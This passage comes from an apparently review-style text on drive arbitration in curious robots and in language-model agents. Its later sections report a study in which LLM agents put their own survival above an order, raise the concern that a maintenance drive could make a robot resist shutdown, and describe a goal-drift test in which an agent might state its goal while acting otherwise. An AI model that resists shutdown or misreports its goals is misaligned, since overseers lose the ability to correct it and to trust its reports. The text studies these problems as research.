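|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.0 | 8 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 24 | 4.6 | 24 |
| 32 | 5.0 | 32 |

Only diversity flattens, because it is a logarithm and empowerment is a sum. The calculation doesn't use the player's motives, and it also reproduces another of the study's findings, that empowerment rises more steeply among players with high diversity.

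The other studies don't show whether the balance between motives shifts over time. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues fitted one pair of weights to all 250 of a person's choices, so the balance is constant in their model. Brändle and colleagues let the effects vary with the number of turns, but did so as a control, not to test for a shift. Kutscher and colleagues' agents had stopped learning before the test began.

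An explorer's behaviour can change while the balance between its motives stays the same, because rewards fade. Suppose that a new room is worth 2 for its novelty and a familiar workshop is worth 1 for the control it offers. An explorer that weights novelty and control equally throughout goes to the room first, then moves to the workshop once the room's novelty has fallen below 1. An observer could wrongly conclude that the explorer has come to care more about control.

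An experiment could separate the two explanations by offering a fresh room, again worth 2, an hour later. An explorer with constant weights would leave the workshop for it. If the weight on novelty had fallen to 0.4, the fresh room would be worth only 0.8 and the explorer would stay. The experiment would have to repeat such choices early and late, with new options equally novel and controllable each time. It would also have to teach people how the new objects work, because experienced players may see more ways to control an unfamiliar object than beginners.

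People get tired and bored as they gain experience, so the researchers would need to randomly assign them to different kinds of practice of the same length. One group might spend an hour encountering new things they couldn't affect, while another spent it mastering a few familiar ones. If the groups then chose differently among the same new options, the difference in their experience would be the likely cause. The researchers could first use simulated explorers with known drives to check that their method can distinguish constant weights from changing ones, and then fit a model of each kind to people's choices.

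## Robots whose designers specify purposes and leave the goals open

A robot's owner wants it to be useful, but often cannot say in advance where it will work or what it will find there. One solution is to give the robot drives such as curiosity and let it choose its own goals. The robot may then learn things its owner has no use for. In a fruit shop, for example, it might spend weeks learning to spin the scales.

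A robot that chooses its own goals may learn things that are no use to anybody, or do things people object to, such as breaking objects or interrupting a conversation. Strict instructions would prevent both, but would also stop the robot from discovering a useful skill nobody had thought to ask for. In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) call this the *autonomy-alignment problem* and compare it to the choice between exploring and exploiting in reinforcement learning, except that the robot is choosing between objectives and not just between actions.

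### Purposes, missions and goals

Their framework, which they revised in 2025, separates what people want from what the robot does about it in a particular place. A human *purpose* is something, such as sorting fruit into containers, that a designer or user wants the robot to achieve, learn or avoid wherever it works. The robot holds its own version of each purpose. This version is a *need* if the designer built it in, and a *mission* if the robot learned it after leaving the factory, for example from a spoken request. This meaning of "need" is broader than Keramati and Gutkin's because it includes curiosity and safety rules as well as keeping the battery charged.

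A *goal* is what a purpose amounts to in one setting. In symbols,

G = {o : f(o) is in P}

where o is something the robot could observe, f translates the observation into the terms of the purpose, and P is the set of outcomes that matter. For sorting fruit, f might give the share of the fruit that lies in a container with only its own kind, and P might contain only the value 1. Bananas in a basket beside pineapples in a crate give 1, and so do apples in a pot beside pears on a plate. The designer can therefore specify the purpose without having seen either shop.

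In this framework, a robot and a person are aligned when their goals include the same states of the world. A robot that has learned to seek smiling people might count a poster of a smiling face as a smiling person, in which case its goal includes a state the person never wanted.

Baldassarre and colleagues divide the problem into four parts: matching the robot's purposes to people's, arbitrating between purposes, turning purposes into goals, and learning the skills to reach those goals. Arbitration includes weighing curiosity and competence against all the robot's other purposes.

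### How a purpose can direct practice

Purposes can narrow what a curious robot learns about. The purpose "learn to handle fruit" lets the robot choose its own exercises but gives it no reason to practise with weighing scales.

The purpose also determines when the robot has learned enough. For an *extrinsic* purpose, the user is satisfied if the robot can reliably reach at least one of the states that fulfil it. For an *intrinsic* purpose, the user wants the robot to master as many of those states as possible, because the actual task will come later. In the simplest case, a robot with an extrinsic purpose should maximise its highest success rate across these states, while one with an intrinsic purpose should maximise its average.

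Suppose one robot can pick up apples 95% of the time, but pears and bananas only 20% of the time. Another succeeds 70% of the time with all three. The first robot is better if the user will accept any fruit, since it can always pick up an apple with 95% success. The second is better if the user may later ask for a specific fruit, since it averages 70% across the three and the first averages 45%. A competence drive that rewards performance suits the first case, and one that rewards competence progress suits the second.

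### A robot that visits people

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate arbitration with a hypothetical robot that has one need and one mission. The need is to keep its battery charged, and the mission, which comes from a user, is to be near a smiling person during the day. Each purpose has a *utility*, which measures how desirable an outcome is for that purpose, and a *priority* π. The robot adds them up:

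U = π(mission) × u(mission) + π(energy) × u(energy)

The user first gives the mission a priority of 10, while the designer has fixed the priority of energy at 2. By day, the robot visits people and neglects its battery. At night a visit has a utility of zero, so the robot goes to charge, but it may disturb a sleeping person on the way. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives visits at night a negative utility. Now the robot visits people by day, leaves them alone at night and recharges when it has to.

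Whether the new priorities would really produce this behaviour depends on the scale of the utilities, which the example leaves open. Suppose a visit has a utility of 1, and charging has a utility that rises from 0 when the battery is full to 4 when it is empty. Charging can then contribute at most 2 × 4 = 8. With a mission priority of 10, a visit always wins and the battery goes flat. With a priority of 5, charging wins once

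2 × 4 × (1 − c) > 5

where c is the level of charge, so the robot goes to the charger when it falls below 37.5%. But if the utility of charging only ran from 0 to 1, it could never contribute more than 2, and the battery would go flat with either priority.

Baldassarre and colleagues argue that a designer who wants to change the balance should change the priorities, not the utilities. If a smiling person has a utility of 1 and a neutral one 0.5, doubling the priority doubles both values, so the robot still finds the smiling person twice as attractive. Squaring the utilities would unintentionally make the smiling person four times as attractive. This rule is sensible for adjusting a robot that already works, but it does not give the utilities a common unit, so someone has to choose their scales before a priority of 5 means anything.

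The robot may also create missions to serve its existing purposes. If purposes are combined in a sum, this could multiply the weight of the original purpose. For example, suppose the energy need has a priority of 2 and leads the robot to add three missions, such as learning where the chargers are and keeping doors open. If each mission also received a priority of 2, the need and its missions would have a combined priority of 8. One way to avoid this would be to divide the original purpose's priority among it and the missions that serve it.

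### A penalty that nothing outweighs

The example also gives no number for the night-time penalty. Suppose a visit at night has a utility of −10. With a priority of 5, it contributes −50, while charging contributes at most 8. If the only charger were beside the bed, the robot would stay out of the bedroom and let its battery go flat.

The user has deliberately created dominance here. At night, whenever the robot could enter the bedroom, one consideration decides what it does, regardless of its battery level. Any penalty above 1.6 would have the same effect, because 5 × 1.6 = 8. With a penalty of 1, the robot would enter the bedroom to charge once its battery fell below 37.5%, so the same kind of term can express either a prohibition or a preference.

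This kind of dominance makes sense if the forbidden outcome is worse than anything the robot could gain by causing it. For example, waking someone is worse than losing a battery charge. But a blanket penalty would also keep a care robot out of the room when it hears someone fall at night. The designer would have to limit the penalty to ordinary nights or add a purpose that outweighs it.

A large penalty is also an unreliable way to forbid something, because it works only while the other terms in the sum stay small. If the designer adds a curiosity drive with a priority of 1 and a reward equal to its prediction error in centimetres, an error of 60 near the bed would outweigh the penalty of −50.

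Another weakness of the penalty in the example is that it is part of the mission and scales with the mission's priority. A user who finds the robot too clingy by day might lower that priority from 5 to 0.5. This would cut the night-time penalty from 50 to 5, and the robot would again enter the bedroom to charge. At a priority of zero, the penalty would disappear. Making the prohibition a separate purpose with its own priority would be safer.

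### A fixed order

The sum suits purposes that the robot can serve together. When purposes compete for its time, Baldassarre and colleagues suggest two kinds of rule. The simpler is a rigid hierarchy, in which the robot satisfies the highest-ranked purpose before it turns to the next.

Suppose energy ranks first and is satisfied at 30% charge, and visiting people ranks second. As in Rietz and colleagues' method, the scale of the lower-ranked utility no longer matters, but the order matters a great deal. If the robot treated the example's priorities of 5 and 2 as a ranking, it would put the mission first and run out of battery.

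A single threshold also causes trouble. The robot charges to 30%, leaves, uses 1% of its battery and turns back. If the walk to the nearest person takes 2%, it never gets there. The usual fix is to have two thresholds, both of which the designer has to choose. If the robot starts charging at 30% and stops at 90%, it has 60% of the battery to work with.

Drives that can never be satisfied are the hardest to place in a hierarchy. In *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020) distinguish *homeostatic* drives, which fall to zero when the robot reaches the right state, from *heterostatic* ones, which never do. If a heterostatic drive sat at the top of a rigid hierarchy, the robot would never pursue its other purposes. A reward for prediction error could have this effect in any room with a source of unpredictable noise.

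Curiosity would therefore need a low priority, getting only the time the other purposes leave, much as White described effectance filling the time between bodily crises. But a robot whose mission is to keep people company may never have spare time to explore in a busy house. Reserving an hour a day for exploration would prevent this but interrupt the mission.

### Choosing by chance

The more flexible rule lets the robot choose between purposes at random, with better odds for those that matter more at that moment:

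Prob(i) = exp(β πᵢ uᵢ) / Σ exp(β πⱼ uⱼ)

The sum runs over all the purposes, and β controls how strongly the choice depends on π × u. At β = 0 every purpose is equally likely to be chosen, and when β is large the robot almost always picks the one with the highest π × u.

With β = 1 and the same utilities as before, a robot that could visit a smiling person or recharge would choose to recharge with these probabilities:

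| Battery charge | Mission priority 5 | Mission priority 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 73% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 5.7% |

With a priority of 5, the robot shifts gradually from visiting to charging, and neither purpose disappears completely. This suits drives such as curiosity better than the hierarchy does, because they would keep a small share of the robot's time even when other purposes were more pressing.

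Choosing actions by probability is a disadvantage for prohibitions. Suppose a visit at night has a utility of −1, the mission's priority is 5 and the battery is full. A visit then has a value of −5 and charging a value of 0, so the robot chooses the visit with a probability of about 0.7%. If it makes a new choice every minute, it will wake the person about three times in an eight-hour night. A penalty of 10 would make a visit extremely unlikely, but only a rule that removes the option can prevent it entirely.

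The priorities can also change as the robot works. Baldassarre and colleagues mention basing them on whether a purpose is currently feasible or how often the robot has recently achieved it, but they do not give a formula. Konidaris and Barto's robots likewise changed their priorities with experience.

Setting priorities by success rate could easily let one mission dominate. Suppose a robot has two missions with equal utilities of 1, and multiplies a basic priority of 5 for each by its recent success rate at that mission. It succeeds 90% of the time at sorting apples and 10% of the time at peeling them, so the priorities are 4.5 and 0.5. With β = 1, it chooses peeling less than 2% of the time, gets little practice and stays bad at it. A rule based on improvement would give peeling a better chance, if the robot tried it often enough at first to detect any progress.

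### Designing drives for a real robot

Richard Duro, one of the framework's two lead authors, had already worked on a more concrete version with Romero and others. Like Keramati and Gutkin, Romero and colleagues measure how far the robot is from a preferred internal state, but the designer chooses a separate function f for each need:

Dⱼ = fⱼ(x − nⱼ)

Here x is the robot's current internal state and nⱼ is the state that would satisfy need j, such as a full battery. The robot tries to reduce its drives, and anything in its surroundings that reduces one becomes a goal. The goal for energy might be a wall socket in one building and a charging mat in another.

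The design has two groups of drives. *Operational* drives cover energy, maintenance, protection from damage and the designer's intended task. *Cognitive* drives reward learning and correspond roughly to curiosity and competence. Romero and colleagues include cognitive drives because, in most environments, few states reduce an operational drive, and the skills a robot learns in the meantime may later help it reach a power socket or finish a task.

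In this version, the shape of each function sets the balance between drives. Suppose the energy drive is the square of the distance from its target and a cognitive drive is the distance itself. A robot that is 0.6 short of energy and 0.4 short of learning has drives of 0.36 and 0.40, so learning comes first even though the battery is further from its target. Their example of a drive against damage is tanh(aI), where I is the intensity of the motors' work and a is a constant. With a = 3, the drive is 0.72 at an intensity of 0.3 and 0.95 at 0.6. It rises quickly at low intensities but never exceeds 1, so a drive without that limit may still outweigh it when the strain is severe.

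The later framework would move this balancing out of the functions and into separate priorities. That makes the designer's choices easier to see and to change one at a time, but a single multiplier cannot make a drive weak at first and strong near the limit, which depends on the shape of the function.

Romero and colleagues built a motivational system of this kind for a real robot and ran experiments to show how a designer could construct and test one. Romero, Bellas and Duro later addressed how to balance the drives automatically in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*. They intended this for robots that work among people or alongside other robots, where a balance chosen in advance is least likely to remain suitable. Demonstrations on real robots are useful evidence that such a design can run. To find out which of two arbitration rules better prevents one drive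 from dominating, the group would have to run both rules on the same robot and record how well it satisfied each drive, as Al-Husaini and Rolf did in their grid worlds.

### What should yield to an instruction

The framework gives designers control of the needs and users control of the missions. This division doesn't protect the needs, because only the ratio of the priorities matters in a weighted sum. The designer had fixed the priority of energy at 2, and the user overrode it by giving the mission a priority of 10. Limiting the priorities users can set would help, as would a rank that users cannot change.

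*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which is about AI agents built on large pretrained models, argues for a fixed priority in which no performance objective justifies going on once the agent has reached a boundary of reliable operation. One advantage is that small gains cannot add up to a reason for doing something forbidden. If crossing a line carries a penalty of 50 and each delivery on the other side gives a reward of 1, an agent that adds its rewards will cross for 51 deliveries, while an agent with a fixed order won't cross for any number. People can also predict what the robot won't do even if they don't know its utilities.

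The case for letting a robot trade safety against its mission is that almost everything it does carries some risk. Suppose each trip across a room has a one-in-a-million chance of knocking someone over. If avoiding harm strictly outranks the mission and standing still is even slightly safer, the robot never moves. If the robot instead assigns such an accident a penalty of 100,000, each trip has an expected penalty of 0.1, and the robot will make a trip worth 1.

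As a compromise, the robot could treat any trip with a risk below one in 100,000 as safe and decide whether to take it based only on the mission. But the designer would still be making the trade-off by choosing the threshold, and the risks would still accumulate, since 1,000 trips just under the limit carry a combined risk of about 1%. Pihlakas's soft constraints are another attempt at a compromise.

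*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) attributes much of AI's difficulty in balancing several aims to the usual practice of adding weighted terms to a single objective, and points out that every animal can balance several aims. Animals are better evidence for trade-offs than for fixed rankings, since a mouse that put safety strictly first would never leave its burrow to eat.

Curiosity and competence should probably yield to almost any user instruction, because the designer included them to prepare the robot for later missions, and postponing them usually does little harm. The drive to keep the battery charged should yield only until the charge falls to the reserve needed to reach a charger or shut down safely. The robot should follow its rules against injuring people whatever the user asks for and however much it would learn by breaking them.

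An instruction to stop should also outrank the robot's maintenance needs. Baldassarre and colleagues review the concern that an agent pursuing a goal may have reason to resist being switched off. A drive to protect its body or keep its battery full could directly give a robot such a reason. If the instruction to stop were just one more weighted term, a robot with a nearly empty battery might ignore it and keep heading for the charger.

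Self-preservation may compete with instructions even when nobody has built it in. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language-model agents into a simple simulated world in which they could run out of energy. In one test, the experimenters told agents to fetch treasure from the north, which meant entering a poison zone. Near the zone's edge, they counted sideways steps and other movements away from the north as hesitation. How the agents balanced survival against the order depended on the model.

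Adding one sentence that described the agent as a player in a simulation game changed survival behaviour considerably, though not in the same way for every model. This suggests that the models were partly acting out what seemed to suit the situation, which makes it doubtful that the behaviour was a genuine survival instinct, as the paper calls it. Either way, no designer had chosen the balance between survival and obedience, and a small change of wording could shift it.

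### Language models with more than one target

Designers can tell a language-model agent its purposes in plain words and instruct it to keep them in balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether two small models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, would keep their purposes in balance over runs of 100 steps. Each model did every task ten times. At each step it received the current numbers and its reward as text, along with the history of the run, and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

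In one task, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each had to keep a single level close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down, and both mostly succeeded. In another, they had two independent levels, each with a target of 100. They could add to a level that was too low but had to wait for random changes to lower one that was too high. A third task had no upper targets. The models could split at most ten units per step between two growing totals with diminishing returns, so they earned the most by keeping the totals about even. A fourth task, harvesting a renewable resource, had only one objective. GPT-4o-mini often harvested too little, and Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much for the resource to recover well.

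With two objectives, the models often handled both properly at first and then neglected one or pushed it far beyond its target. These are the results of five individual runs after 100 steps:

| Task | Model | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both at 100 | GPT-4o-mini | 105 | 327 |
| Keep both at 100 | GPT-4o-mini | 103 | 11,078 |
| Increase both evenly | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,076 | 154 |
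| Increase both evenly, with a hint | GPT-4o-mini | 125 | 1,105 |
| Increase both evenly, with a hint | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 659 | 571 |

In the first of these runs, GPT-4o-mini kept both levels within about ten of the target for about 40 steps before the second level began to climb. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the hint, an explicit reminder to balance the objectives, improved results considerably. Some runs still failed, however, and a model that had gone wrong usually did not recover.

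This did not earn the models more reward. Rewards fell when a level went above its target, so the behaviour the designers wanted also earned the most reward. Metoyer's agents with a reset action failed in a similar way, by settling into behaviour that earned less than solving the task. If we use square roots to represent diminishing returns, the totals of 1,076 and 154 have a combined value of about 45, while an even split of the same harvest would have been worth about 50.

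Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may fall back on maximising a single quantity, perhaps because their training combined different rewards linearly. They may also drift into odd behaviour during long, repetitive tasks. In a later version of the paper, the explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose favour most is that the models increasingly copy the pattern of their own recent actions and lose track of the instructions.

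The run that ended at 11,078 fits this explanation well. From step 31, GPT-4o-mini added 15, 20, 25, 30 and then 35 to the second level, and with a few interruptions its additions reached 325 by step 99. This looks more like continuing a number sequence than trying to get more reward. The explanation does not show why the models managed a single target so much better, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave as an open question. Since each new message contained all the information the model needed, they could test the idea by deleting the history and checking whether the runaway behaviour disappeared.

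The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose runs to illustrate each pattern and did not calculate overall scores, although they published the raw data. Current models are far more capable than the two they tested and may do much better.

Other tests used longer tasks. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, told agents to minimise the emissions of an investment portfolio, then exposed them to the competing goal of making a profit. Some runs exceeded 140,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The experimenters asked the agents what their goal was and used another language model to sort the answers into the original goal, the competing one, a mixture of the two, or none of these. This method can detect a change of goal only in what the agent reports. An agent could state its original goal correctly while buying whatever was most profitable,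 so its answers need to be checked against its trades.

Pihlakas and colleagues also point to Vending-Bench, in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. The agents had to manage stock, prices and daily fees over more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some runs, and these failures had no clear connection with the model's memory filling up. Some happened because the model forgot orders or misread delivery dates, so failure on a long task with several objectives does not always mean that the agent pursued one objective at the expense of the others.

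Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training language models on rewards with diminishing returns, but their tests do not show whether this would work. The models in the tests only read such rewards as text and were never trained on them.
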